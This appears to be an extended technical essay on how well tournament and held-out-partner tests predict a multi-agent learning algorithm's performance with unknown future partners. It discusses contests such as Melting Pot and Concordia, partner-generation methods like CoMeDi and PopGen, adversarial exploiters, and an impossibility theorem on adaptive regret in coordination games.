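*Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (Popovici, 2017) compares two problems that each partly resemble this one. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that already have answers, such as photographs that people have labelled as showing a balloon or not. The designer can check a candidate program only against these labelled examples. In test-based co-optimization, the designer can run any test, but each one uses resources. Popovici's example is deciding where to put a limited number of safety valves in a network of water pipes, where a computer can simulate any pattern of damage.

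A tournament looks like the pipe problem, because the tester can arrange a match between any two existing programs. For partners that don't exist yet, the tester is closer to someone with a fixed set of labelled photographs. Next year's photographs of balloons will probably resemble this year's, and few people will take them to fool the classifier, but a designer of learning algorithms can't count on future partners resembling current ones or on few of them being built to fool the algorithm.

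Popovici also explains that a designer needs a fresh test set for each unbiased estimate. If the designer changes the program after seeing its score, a second score on the same tests will tend to be too high.

Keeping some tests secret solves this problem of reuse. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest for language-model agents whose organisers did this. The organisers could also guarantee that both the public and the secret scenarios would reward cooperation, but outside a contest nobody can guarantee that later partners will have anything in common with earlier ones.

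In a small example from Popovici, three candidates, a, b and c, face two tests, and each candidate gets a penalty of 0 or 1 on each test. All 64 possible tables of results are equally likely. Suppose the designer runs one test on candidate a, which gets a penalty of 1. Its expected total is now 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while b and c each have an expected total of 1, so the designer should prefer b or c. Candidate a's disadvantage comes entirely from the test already run, because all three candidates still have an expected penalty of 0.5 on the other test.

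A lead in a tournament predicts a lead against new partners only if some possible results are more likely than others. The designer needs a reason to believe this, such as evidence that new partners will resemble the old ones. Designers often have such a reason. For example, a program that cooperates with twenty different reciprocating strategies will probably cooperate with the next one too. But this inference depends on knowledge about the partners and can't be drawn from the tournament scores alone.

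### How much of a measured lead survives

Without any such knowledge, a test still supports a limited conclusion. Let λ be the share of an algorithm's matches that will be with unknown partners (the share written ε in the deployment example at the start). Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and algorithm A leads a rival by d in the test. In the worst case, unknown partners give A nothing and the rival 1. A's overall lead is then

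(1 − λ) · d − λ,

which is above zero only if λ is less than d/(1 + d). For a lead of 0.05, the limit is 4.8 per cent. The next table applies the formula to some leads from earlier tournaments, with payoffs rescaled where necessary.

| Lead | Size, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Certain to survive while λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat over Borufsen's program, in the re-run of Axelrod's second tournament | 0.003 | 0.3% |
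| Q-learning over RVσ(t), in MALT | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Q-learning over the random entrant, in MALT | 0.234 | 19% |

The limits for close contests are so low that even a few new partners could reverse the order. They are also very pessimistic, because they are based on unknown partners treating the two algorithms in opposite ways. If the designer has reason to think that unknown partners favour the rival by at most g on average, the lead remains as long as λ is below d/(d + g). With d = 0.05 and g = 0.2, the limit rises from 4.8 to 20 per cent.

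A proof about the algorithm can also help. If A is certain to earn at least v against every partner, its average after deployment is at least

(1 − λ) · V(A, μ) + λ · v.

In long matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat scores at least 1 point per round against any partner, and it averaged 2.5 against the four simple strategies, weighted equally. If half of its later partners were unknown, it would still average at least 1.75. Always cooperate averaged 2.25 but can score as low as 0, so its guaranteed average would be only about 1.13.

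A floor helps a designer avoid disaster more than it helps them be sure of having picked the better of two algorithms. On the scale from 0 to 1, tit-for-tat's floor is 0.2, so a rival can outscore it by at most 0.8 with unknown partners. For a lead of 0.05, this raises the limit on λ only from 4.8 to 5.9 per cent.

If an algorithm earns almost nothing against some partner in the pool, its worst case is at least that bad, whichever partners are added later. A tournament can therefore permanently establish that an algorithm has a weakness, but no number of successful matches can show that it has none.

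### Designers who respond to the choice

The calculation so far treats the known partners as fixed, but the people who deploy them can replace them. Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* distinguishes the base game, in which programs interact and earn payoffs, from the learning game, in which each person chooses a learning algorithm to deploy and receives whatever it earns. Clifton and Riché argue that doing well against a specified set of players isn't enough, because people choose their algorithms strategically.

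*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft from June 2020, had made the same point about "non-strategic opponents". It adds that it isn't enough for copies of an algorithm to reach an equilibrium of the base game in self-play, because one of the designers might still earn more by deploying a different learning algorithm.

The ten-round results for tit-for-tat, always defect and always cooperate show how large the effect can be. The first column of scores below is for the mixture of 20 per cent tit-for-tat, 20 per cent always defect and 60 per cent always cooperate. The second is for the case where every partner's designer has learned which algorithm is in use and switched to whichever of the three strategies earns the most against it.

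| | Score in the original mixture | Score after partners respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25.8 | 30 |
| Always defect | 34.8 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 24 | 0 |

Always-defect loses its lead because its partners stop cooperating. Always-cooperate ends with nothing because everyone exploits it. Tit-for-tat gains because partners do best by cooperating with it. This reversal happens without any new programs, so λ is still zero. Even a complete collection of the world's algorithms would not have prevented it. The designer needs to compare each algorithm in the mixture of algorithms that would follow from deploying it, but a tournament compares them all in the same mixture.

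Clifton and Riché also built a program to exploit L-TFT (learning tit-for-tat), their own algorithm. L-TFT learns behaviour that maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and uses a statistical test to check whether its partner is learning to do the same. If the test indicates that it isn't, L-TFT punishes the partner for one episode of 20 rounds. The designer has to set how much evidence the test requires. The exploiter simulates this test as it plays and behaves selfishly only when it predicts that the test won't detect it.

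L-TFT played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 4,000 rounds under several settings, with mutual cooperation giving each player −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Two copies of L-TFT earned −1.11 each with the most tolerant setting, and −1.28 and −1.20 with the strictest. A designer who looked only at self-play would choose the tolerant setting, but the exploiter could then earn −0.98 and leave L-TFT with −1.41.

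The strict setting does well against this exploiter, earning −0.91 while the exploiter earns −1.81. But once L-TFT is strict, the other designer does better by switching from the exploiter to a strict L-TFT too. The tolerant setting again earns slightly more against that partner, so the cycle can restart. In the only equilibrium of this learning game, both designers choose at random between two programs, with expected payoffs of −1.23 and −1.08.

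Some steps in this cycle depend on small differences between averages of ten runs, with standard errors of up to 0.1, so chance could explain those differences. L-TFT also reached mutual cooperation with every version of the exploiter by the end of the matches, so the exploitation was temporary. Still, the experiment shows that no earlier pool could have included this partner, because nobody could have written a program to simulate L-TFT's test before knowing what the test was. Clifton and Riché's answer is to look for a learning equilibrium, in which no designer gains by being the only one to switch algorithms.

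People can also respond without changing the program. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) models users who each have a fixed learning agent but decide what to tell it about their preferences. The paper calls a situation manipulation-free if no user gains by misreporting when the others are truthful. This condition can easily fail. In Chicken, a user could tell their agent that crashing is better than giving way. The agent would then never give way, and a partner that learns from its payoffs would eventually always give way. A tester who ran the same program with truthful instructions would have seen quite different behaviour.

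This argument is strongest for algorithms that are widely used and easy to observe. Few people would write an exploiter for a program they rarely encounter. But a good tournament result may lead more people to adopt an algorithm, which gives other designers more reason to study it.

### How quickly partners change

One reply is that people replace deployed systems slowly, so test results stay useful for a time. The old e-commerce agents in Stone and colleagues' example will go on behaving as they do now, because nobody can change them. Suppose that each year a share r of the remaining known partners, counted by matches, gives way to unknown algorithms. After t years,

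λ = 1 − (1 − r)^t.

The next table shows how long a measured lead is certain to last if every partner is known at the start and the known partners that remain stay in the same proportions to one another.

| Lead | 1% replaced per year | 10% per year | 50% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 years | 5.6 months | 26 days |
| 0.20 | 18 years | 1.7 years | 3.2 months |

So the reply works for a clear lead in a field that changes slowly, but not for a narrow lead in a fast-changing one. The reply also depends on those two conditions. Private programs that companies already use but have never released count towards λ from the first day. If partners switch among known algorithms, as in the example where always defect fell from first place, the lead can disappear while λ is still zero.

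To judge how far to rely on slow turnover, a designer could use records of deployed matches to measure what share of them involves program versions that were in the test, and how fast that share falls. An update to an existing program should count as a replacement if it changes how the program plays. The designer could also compare an algorithm's earnings in use with the tournament's prediction. If they differed by more than chance would explain, the partners or their weights would have changed.

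Another check is to use past algorithms. A researcher could rank the programs published before a certain year by their results against one another, then by their results against programs published later, and measure how much the leads shrank. This would estimate g for past newcomers, although future ones might differ more.

Turnover may be fast among language models. Willis and colleagues published their study in 2025, and by 2026 Zúñiga Bolívar could repeat it with newer models from the same companies. But a new model's release doesn't show how many users switch to it, so estimating the turnover rate still requires usage records. Those records could also help distinguish ordinary turnover from strategic responses to a new algorithm. If designers are responding to the algorithm, those whose programs often meet it should replace or retune them sooner than those whose programs rarely do.

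## Held-out agents, contests and generated partners as stand-ins

Designers can't sample future partners, so they have to test with substitutes. They can keep some agents secret during development, invite other people to submit agents, generate artificial partners, or train an adversary to exploit the finished algorithm. Each substitute leaves out some of the partners an algorithm may meet after deployment.

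### Residents and visitors

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds for testing how agents behave among unfamiliar agents. It separates a world's layout and rules, called the substrate, from the other agents in it, called the background population. An entrant trains a focal population on the substrate, and these agents do not meet the background population until the test.

Each test scenario combines the two groups. In resident mode, most players are focal agents and a few are strangers. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with other agents' habits. Suppose eight robots pair off at random to play the corridor game. If seven always swerve left and one always swerves right, each of the seven meets another left-swerver in six encounters out of seven, on average, and earns an average of 0.86. A single left-swerver among seven right-swervers collides every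 time and earns 0. A high resident score can therefore come mostly from encounters between agents that trained together.

The organisers also have to build the background population. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe imagining a behaviour, training an agent with rewards for it, and checking the result in 10 to 30 trial episodes. They also used short scripts to combine trained behaviours. In Clean Up, for example, where apples grow only if players clean a shared river, one agent cleans only while others are cleaning. The background population therefore contains only behaviours that the organisers thought of and managed to train.

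### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

More than 600 people entered the 2023 contest, which used four substrates with 7 to 16 players. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. The final had 51 held-out scenarios and 23 teams. A team's score was the average return of its focal agents, rescaled so that a score above 1.0 beat the best published baseline. Eight of the 23 finalists scored above 1.0.

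The winning entry followed hand-written rules, with a separate set for each substrate, and did not learn. Its designers refined the rules by watching how they performed. The rules included a way to tell focal players from background players, much as Southampton's programs recognised each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The entry came first overall, although it did badly in the substrate based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

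Teams whose own agents earned a lot often left the background agents with little. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then divided its territory between them. The contest score didn't include the background agents' returns, so there was no penalty for this. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare and rank entrants on each substrate separately.

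Before the final, the teams received scores on 12 of its 51 secret scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could change their agents in response. The organisers had drawn the secret scenarios from the same classes as the public ones, and later suspected that the two sets were too alike. The eight successful teams therefore showed that they could handle new agents of familiar kinds. The organisers collected 23 teams' work but never paired one team's agents with another's.

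### Language-model agents in Concordia

The next contest, held in late 2024, did bring entrants together. It used Concordia, a platform that runs simulations in ordinary language, with a language model as game master deciding the result of each attempted action. Smith and colleagues report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Tasks in the five substrates included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

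Each team wrote a program that determined what its agent remembered and how it reasoned before acting. All the programs were built around the same language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Sharing a model made the contest fairer, but it also made the agents more alike than strangers would be outside the contest.

The first part of the final used 14 held-out scenarios with background players written by the organisers. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following a convention lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points each. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests they had tuned their agents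 too closely to the public scenarios.

Smith and colleagues also tried to predict an agent's scores from labels describing what each scenario demanded. Such predictions would help a designer who could describe future partners but not run them. They were usually better than guessing the agent's average score, but worse for some agents.

The top five agents and the baseline then played each other. The table gives their Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The two columns come from different groups of players, so ratings can only be compared within a column.

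| Agent | With the organisers' players | With each other |
|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffy agent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| Cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

Megamind fell from first place to last. Only 26 Elo points separated the top five in the first part, so Megamind would beat the fifth-placed agent in about 54 per cent of comparisons, and chance alone could have changed their order. But Megamind had been 111 points above the baseline and finished 26 below it. Three voting methods that Smith and colleagues used as a check placed Megamind fourth and the baseline last, and all three, like Elo, put Cgcal first. The results suggest that performance with the organisers' players predicted performance with other teams' agents poorly, although six players are too few to measure how poorly.

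A contest supplies partners written by independent authors, whose ideas the organisers might never have had. But these authors chose to enter, worked to the same deadline and tried to win under the same scoring rule. The contest leaves out people with other aims, such as a company whose agent must never lose money on a deal.

### Generated partners

Contests take months, so researchers often generate partners by computer. Much of this work concerns zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents with a common goal must work together at their first meeting. Researchers usually create a population of partners, then train a learner A to maximise its average payoff with them, which is V(A, μ) with equal weights. If the population contains only one way of doing the task, the learner will probably fail with partners that do it differently.

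Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, compared four existing ways of making a population diverse:

- Self-play relies on different random starts for variety.
- Fictitious co-play (FCP) adds half-trained versions of the same partners, so that the learner also meets less skilled ones.
- Maximum-entropy training (MEP) gives a bonus when the population's average behaviour is hard to predict.
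- CoMeDi trains partners one at a time. It rewards each for doing well with its own copy and badly with whichever earlier partner suits it best.

The corridor game shows how MEP and CoMeDi differ. One robot that swerves left and one that swerves right average half left, half right. Two robots that each toss a coin have the same average, so MEP gives both pairs the same bonus, and the coin-tossers are worse off only because their payoffs are lower. CoMeDi compares partners directly. If the first partner swerves left, a second left-swerver would earn 1 with its own copy and 1 with the first partner, for a score of 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, where 0.25 is the weight CoMeDi puts on incompatibility. A right-swerver would earn 1 with its own copy and 0 with the first partner, for a score of 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 1, so training favours it.

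A candidate could also get a low joint payoff by recognising strangers and failing on purpose. To discourage this, CoMeDi adds a term that rewards cooperating after a change of partner. It has the candidate play with the earlier partner for a while, replaces that partner with a copy of the candidate, and rewards what the two copies earn from then on.

Teiletche and colleagues object that statistical measures can count two cooks as different because they walk different routes while doing the same job. Their method, PopGen, uses a language model to describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description, and the first model revises the program if it doesn't. The finished programs fitted their descriptions in 66 per cent of trials on average.

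The researchers wrote four test partners by hand for each of four environments and didn't show these partners to the language models. The gap between training and held-out partners was largest in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup. The table gives the average team reward over five runs.

| How the learner's partners were made | With training partners | With held-out partners |
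|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 134 | 63 |
| FCP | 157 | 41 |
| MEP | 126 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | 313 | 86 |
| PopGen | 212 | 121 |

A tester who saw only the first column would have chosen CoMeDi. In the other three environments the gaps were smaller, and some learners did slightly better with the held-out partners. A fall in reward can also mean that the new partners are less capable. One of the held-out cooks, for example, loads the pot and never serves. One way to separate the two causes is to train another learner on the held-out partners to estimate how much reward was possible with them. Melting Pot used agents trained on its test scenarios as a reference point of this kind.

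PopGen's lead in Overcooked depends on a single partner. The table below gives the team reward with each of the four.

| Held-out cook | PopGen | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |

Without the second cook, CoMeDi would lead by 88 to 47. The last two cooks produce such similar results that they may be nearly the same test, and merging them would increase PopGen's lead. The evidence for PopGen is stronger in the other environments, where it had the highest average with all twelve held-out partners.

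The held-out cooks may also suit PopGen because they are specialists who do one or two jobs, like the "onion-to-pot master" that the paper gives as an example of a behaviour the language model might propose. Keeping the test partners secret prevented copying, but PopGen's designers still decided what an unfamiliar cook would be like.

*CooT* draws its training and test partners from the same pool. The researchers built the pool by training agents with hidden preferences for particular events in the game, each alongside an agent that learned to respond to it. They selected the most varied pairs for training and chose the test partners with a sampling method that favours dissimilar agents. This spreads the test across the behaviours in the pool, but it can't include behaviours that the chosen preferences don't produce.

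### Training on a mixture

A varied pool can prepare a learner for strangers. It can also determine whether learners cooperate with each other, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1.

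Each learner played half of its matches with another learner and half with a simple, randomly generated strategy. Five probabilities define such a strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner, a neural network, received no label identifying its partner. It took the whole match history as input, so it could infer who it was playing and adapt without any change to its parameters, a process called in-context inference.

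The learners came to cooperate with each other under both of the training methods that the researchers tried. Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient, had the opposite result:

- In the first, the researchers told each learner which simple strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner.
- In the second, they removed the simple strategies, so the learners met only each other.

Both ablations ended in mutual defection. According to Weis and colleagues, learners come to cooperate because adapting to a partner exposes them to pressure from it. Matches with unknown simple strategies teach a learner to identify its partner and find a good reply. A partner can exploit this through extortion, which means rewarding the learner for cooperating more than its fair share. When two learners try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A learner that knows its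 partner from the start does not need to infer anything from the partner's moves, so this pressure never develops.

The researchers also tested these steps separately. They froze a learner that had adapted to the simple strategies and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two extorting agents then trained together, they moved towards cooperation. With one of the training methods, some pairs later returned to defection, so the last step isn't reliable.

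The second ablation also changed more than one thing for learners trained with Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). These learners normally begin by studying matches between simple strategies, and the researchers replaced these with random moves. Learners trained with the other method, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), have no such preparation and defected too, so removing the partners probably has an effect of its own.

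These experiments show that the choice of training mixture can make learners cooperate instead of defect, but none of them tested cooperation with partners from outside the training pool. The random strategies cover everything that depends only on the previous round, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger, but not tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the previous two. The researchers also didn't pair their learners with learners from separate runs, or with other people's algorithms such as LOLA.

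### Adversaries trained against a frozen algorithm

A tester can also look for the partner that would do an algorithm the most damage. The tester first freezes the algorithm's parameters, though the algorithm can still react to moves within a match. A second player then faces an ordinary single-learner problem, with the history of the match as the state, and the tester can use any reinforcement learning method to search for a best reply.

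Let b(A) be the highest average payoff that any partner could get from the frozen algorithm A. If training produces an adversary B, then

V(B, A) ≤ b(A),

because B is only one of the possible partners. Apart from sampling error, the measured payoff is therefore a lower bound. Training more adversaries and keeping the best result can only raise it, as the eight extra learners did in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark.

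In a game of pure conflict, the adversary's gain is A's loss, so one search finds both the adversary's highest payoff and A's lowest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tester needs two separate searches. Against tit-for-tat, an adversary trained to maximise its own payoff would learn to cooperate, and the tester would not discover that constant defection holds tit-for-tat to a payoff of about 1 per round. To find that weakness, the tester has to train another adversary to minimise A's payoff.

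An adversary's failure to exploit a learner is weak evidence that the learner is hard to exploit, because the adversary may be bad at exploiting. Weis and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their two training methods, A2C and PPI. An A2C adversary earned about 1.25 a round from a frozen A2C learner, while a PPI adversary earned about 0.9 from a frozen PPI learner. They note that the PPI learner may be harder to exploit or the A2C adversary may be better at exploiting. Training both kinds of adversary against both frozen learners would help settle which explanation is right.

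Some weaknesses are almost impossible to find by trial and error, such as that of the program that cooperates for ever after a secret opening sequence. If the sequence had 30 moves, random play would find it in about one match in a billion, and a learner would get no reward for the first 29 correct moves to guide it towards the last. An adversary trained for a million matches would almost certainly miss the weakness, and the program would appear safe, although someone who read the code would see the problem at once.

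Even a successful adversary shows only what could happen, not how often such a partner will appear, so it can't replace V(A, μ).

### Which partners to hold out

A tester who has a collection of partners still has to decide which to keep for the final test. This choice determines how those partners are unfamiliar to the algorithm being tested.

| Partners held out by | What is new in the test | What usually stays the same |
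|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The chance events during training | Method, author and period |
| Training method | How the partners acquired their behaviour | Author and period |
| Author | The designer's ideas and aims | Period and, in a contest, the rules |
| Publication date | What designers know and which rivals they have studied | Some authors and methods |

Splitting partners by random seed is the easiest way to hold some out, and often the weakest test. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues found that 20 self-play policies from different seeds spent 80 per cent of their recorded task actions fetching onions and putting them in the pot, and almost never served. Holding out a few of these policies would have tested the learner with partners much like those it trained with. In a second game, two agents had to meet at one of four landmarks, and populations of four self-play policies covered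 2.8 landmarks on average. Four independent random choices would cover about 2.7, although the researchers describe the result as a collapse. In one of the five populations, all four policies chose the same landmark, so a learner could have passed a test on held-out seeds by always going there.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured the difference between splitting by seed and splitting by method. Two players landed a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers made partners in four ways: FCP; population-based training (PBT), in which each agent learns with the rest of a group; a method labelled MARL, in which pairs of agents learn together; and a method that produced constrained partners, with delayed reactions and limited perception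 modelled on measurements of people. Each type of learner then played with new partners made by its own method and by the other three.

| Learner's training partners | New partners, same method | Partners from other methods | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |

The falls for PBT and FCP are larger than chance would explain, so a test split by seed would have overstated how well these learners do with other kinds of partner. But Simmons and colleagues warn against comparing the changes directly, because the constrained partners were the hardest for every learner. Their published averages imply that without the constrained partners, PBT's fall shrinks to about 10 points and FCP's to between 22 and 23, while MARL rises slightly. Most of the loss thus came from one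 unusual group, which suggests that the difficulty of a split by method depends on the most unusual method the tester includes.

The same researchers plan to test whether cross-play rankings hold with people. Their study, in which 100 participants will play alone and with each of the four types of learner, had not taken place when the paper appeared. So far they have compared agents with people only in solo play, using 20 volunteers. On a statistical measure of distance, the constrained partners were 4.12 from the volunteers and unconstrained agents were 7.41, while two random halves of the volunteers were typically 1.19 apart. The constrained partners therefore imitate people's solo play better, but this doesn't show that a learner's rank with them predicts its rank with people.

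Testing with agents written by other people introduces ideas that the tester didn't have. The Concordia contest is the best example here, and its leader's fall shows how much results can change when other teams supply the partners. But its entrants all worked in the same few months and couldn't study one another's finished agents beforehand.

A split by publication date comes closest to testing an algorithm with partners not yet invented, especially if the later partners also have different authors. Designers of later algorithms may have read about the earlier ones and prepared for them. Neither of the two contests held partners out by date, and neither did any of the studies of trained agents above. The rock-paper-scissors programs came from two successive competitions, so a researcher could train on the first set and test on the second, but Lanctot and colleagues divided them at random.

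Axelrod's two tournaments amount to an early test of this kind, although he didn't plan them as one. Entrants to the second could read his analysis of the first. Tit-for-tat still won, but tit-for-two-tats did much worse than his calculation for the first had suggested. These cases are too few to estimate how often a leading algorithm keeps its place, but they show that both outcomes are possible.

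To run such a test fairly, the researcher has to fix the algorithm's design and settings using only what was available before the cut-off date. This is difficult if a language model helps to write the algorithm or its training partners, because a recent model's training data may include descriptions of the later strategies. A split by date also can't include reactions to an algorithm that nobody has seen. To test for those, the designer would have to publish the algorithm with its results and then invite new entries, following Axelrod's order.

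## Why no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner

A test with stand-ins covers only the partners that somebody has managed to write, train or invite. A proof can also cover partners nobody has imagined. For example, one proof sets a floor for tit-for-tat's long-run score, though the floor is modest. A designer would like to prove that an algorithm eventually earns about as much with each partner as the best of a few simple strategies would have. Loftin and Oliehoek showed that no algorithm can do this with every adaptive partner, even if it knows the payoffs, the match never ends and the partner forgives every early mistake.

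### Two kinds of regret

Let G(a, b) be the learner's payoff when it plays a and its partner plays b. If the two players' actions in round n are aₙ and bₙ, the learner's external regret over s rounds is

max over e of (1/s) · Σ [G(e, bₙ) − G(aₙ, bₙ)],

where e is any single action. This keeps the partner's moves fixed, whereas adaptive regret counts how the partner would have reacted to e:

R(A, B) = max over e in E of V(e, B) − V(A, B).

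Here E is a set of comparison strategies, and V(e, B) is what the learner would have earned by following e from the first round.

A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an external regret of 2, as in the earlier example, but no adaptive regret. A player who always defects has no external regret but an adaptive regret of 2, because cooperating would have earned 3 a round instead of 1.

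Research on matches of finite length uses a closely related measure called policy regret, which *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes as the natural benchmark for partners that adapt strategically. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives an example in which policy regret differs greatly from external regret. A learner knows nothing about its partner at the start, so its design alone determines its first policy. Suppose the partner is unhelpful forever if the learner starts with that policy, and helpful forever if it starts with any other. The learner has zero external regret, yet it could have earned far more by starting with a different policy.

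### Partners that never forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek's first example has the same difficulty. The learner plays left or right, and the partner plays left, right or a safe action. The table gives the learner's payoffs.

| | Partner: left | Partner: right | Partner: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner: left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner: right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays left as long as the learner does, but plays safe for ever once the learner has played right. Another does the same with left and right swapped. A learner that knew which partner it was facing could earn 2 in every round. The partner's first move reveals which one it is, but the learner sees that move only after making its own, when a wrong choice can no longer be undone.

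If the learner starts with left with probability p, it can average at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p against the partner that demands left, and 2 − p against the other. No p gives 2 against both. Tossing a coin is the best compromise, which gives 3/2 against each and leaves an adaptive regret of 1/2.

Such unforgiving partners are plausible even in a cooperative task, since a cautious program might well retreat to a safe action when its partner does something unexpected. But a test that a learner must pass before receiving any information is unfair, so the natural fix is to consider only forgiving partners.

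### Flexible and open-ended partners

Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if the learner can evaluate any strategy in E within a fixed time, whatever has happened before. More exactly, each strategy e must have a value m(e), and there must be constants c and r, with r above 1/4, such that after any history

expected |average payoff from playing e for s rounds − m(e)| ≤ c / s^r.

Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to always cooperate and always defect. It repeats the player's previous move, so only the first payoff in a trial can differ from the rest, and the average over s rounds is off by at most 4/s. A trial of 100 rounds therefore measures either strategy's average payoff to within 0.04 points. Grim trigger isn't flexible, because always cooperate earns 3 a round if the player has never defected and 0 if it has.

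Some algorithms have no adaptive regret against flexible partners, but fictitious play is not always flexible. Suppose the partner in the left-right game shares the learner's payoffs and uses fictitious play. The learner plays left for 1,000 rounds and then tries right. Its partner keeps predicting left until the learner has played right as often as left, so the learner earns 0 for the next 1,000 rounds and 2 a round after that. If it had first played left a million times, the trial would have needed a million rounds. No choice of c and r can allow for a delay that keeps growing with the number of earlier rounds of left. For example, with c = 10 and r = 1/2, a trial of 400 rounds should be accurate to within 0.5. But after 800 rounds of left, 400 rounds of right earn an average of 0, although the long-run value is 2.

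A guarantee that excludes such a well-known algorithm is not very reassuring. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore weakened the condition. A partner is open-ended if

V(e, B | h) = m(e) for every e in E and every history h,

where V(e, B | h) is the long-run average from playing e for ever after h. The partner may take as long as it likes to adjust to e, provided that it always does so in the end. Every flexible partner is open-ended. Fictitious play is open-ended with respect to fixed actions in all games with shared payoffs and finitely many actions. If the learner repeats one action for long enough, that action comes to dominate the partner's record, and the partner switches to the best reply.

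With an open-ended partner, no mistake is permanent. At any moment the learner can switch to the best action, keep to it, and earn that action's full value in the long run. The learner then only has to find out which action is best.

### The impossibility theorem

The main result concerns a coordination game with N actions, in which matching the partner's action pays 1 and anything else pays 0. The corridor game is the case N = 2. The comparison set E contains only the N strategies that repeat a single action. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that if N is at least 3, then for every learning algorithm A there is an open-ended partner B with

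R(A, B) ≥ ½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)².

Here δ is any number between 0 and (N − 2)/N. For very small δ, the bound is 0.056 at N = 3 and 0.32 at N = 10, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows. The best fixed action earns 1 per round against the partners in the proof, so a learner with ten actions loses at least about a third of what it could have earned.

The proof depends on what the learner does when its partner plays at random. The learner either eventually settles on one action or keeps changing actions forever. For each case, there is a different adaptive partner that it can't learn to cooperate with.

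Suppose the learner is certain to settle on an action eventually. Then there is some round τ by which it has settled with probability at least 1 − δ. At least one of its N actions, call it k, has probability at most 1/N of being the one it settles on. The partner plays at random for τ rounds. After that, it plays k whenever the learner played k in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random.

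This partner is open-ended because, whatever came before, playing k forever earns 1 a round in the long run and any other action earns 1/N. But a learner that has settled on another action sees the same thing it would see with a partner that always plays at random, so it never gets a reason to try k again and averages 1/N. Even if we credit the learner with 1 a round whenever it settles on k or settles late, its expected average is at most 1/N + 1/N + δ, so its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ.

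For example, a learner with ten actions might try each one 100 times and then keep the one that matched most often. If the partner plays at random during these trials, the learner gains no information from them and keeps each action with probability 1/10. Suppose the partner rewards only action 7 after round 1,000. The learner's expected average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so its regret is 0.81.

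A learner that never stops exploring can still fail to cooperate. If it is certain to leave its current action eventually, a partner that knows the algorithm can calculate a waiting time long enough that the learner will almost certainly switch before it ends. Each time the learner starts on an action, the partner calculates this time and plays at random until it has passed. If the learner is still on the same action, the partner then matches it until the learner changes again.

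All N actions now have a long-run value of 1, because a learner that repeated any one of them forever would eventually outlast the wait. But the partner sets its waiting times so that the learner's chance of outlasting the wait is at most δ/2 in its first stretch on one action, δ/4 in the second, δ/8 in the third, and so on. These chances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner faces only random play and averages 1/N. Its regret is therefore at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

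Suppose the learner has a 1 per cent chance of switching actions in each round, and δ is 0.01. The probability that it keeps the same action for k more rounds is 0.99^k, which falls below 0.005 when k is 528. The partner therefore waits 528 rounds in the first stretch and about 69 rounds longer in each later one. With ten actions, the learner's regret is at least 0.89. Its stretches last about 100 rounds on average, so the wait grows by roughly 0.7 rounds for every round already played. The wait grows no faster than with fictitious play, which may need as many rounds to switch actions as have already been played.

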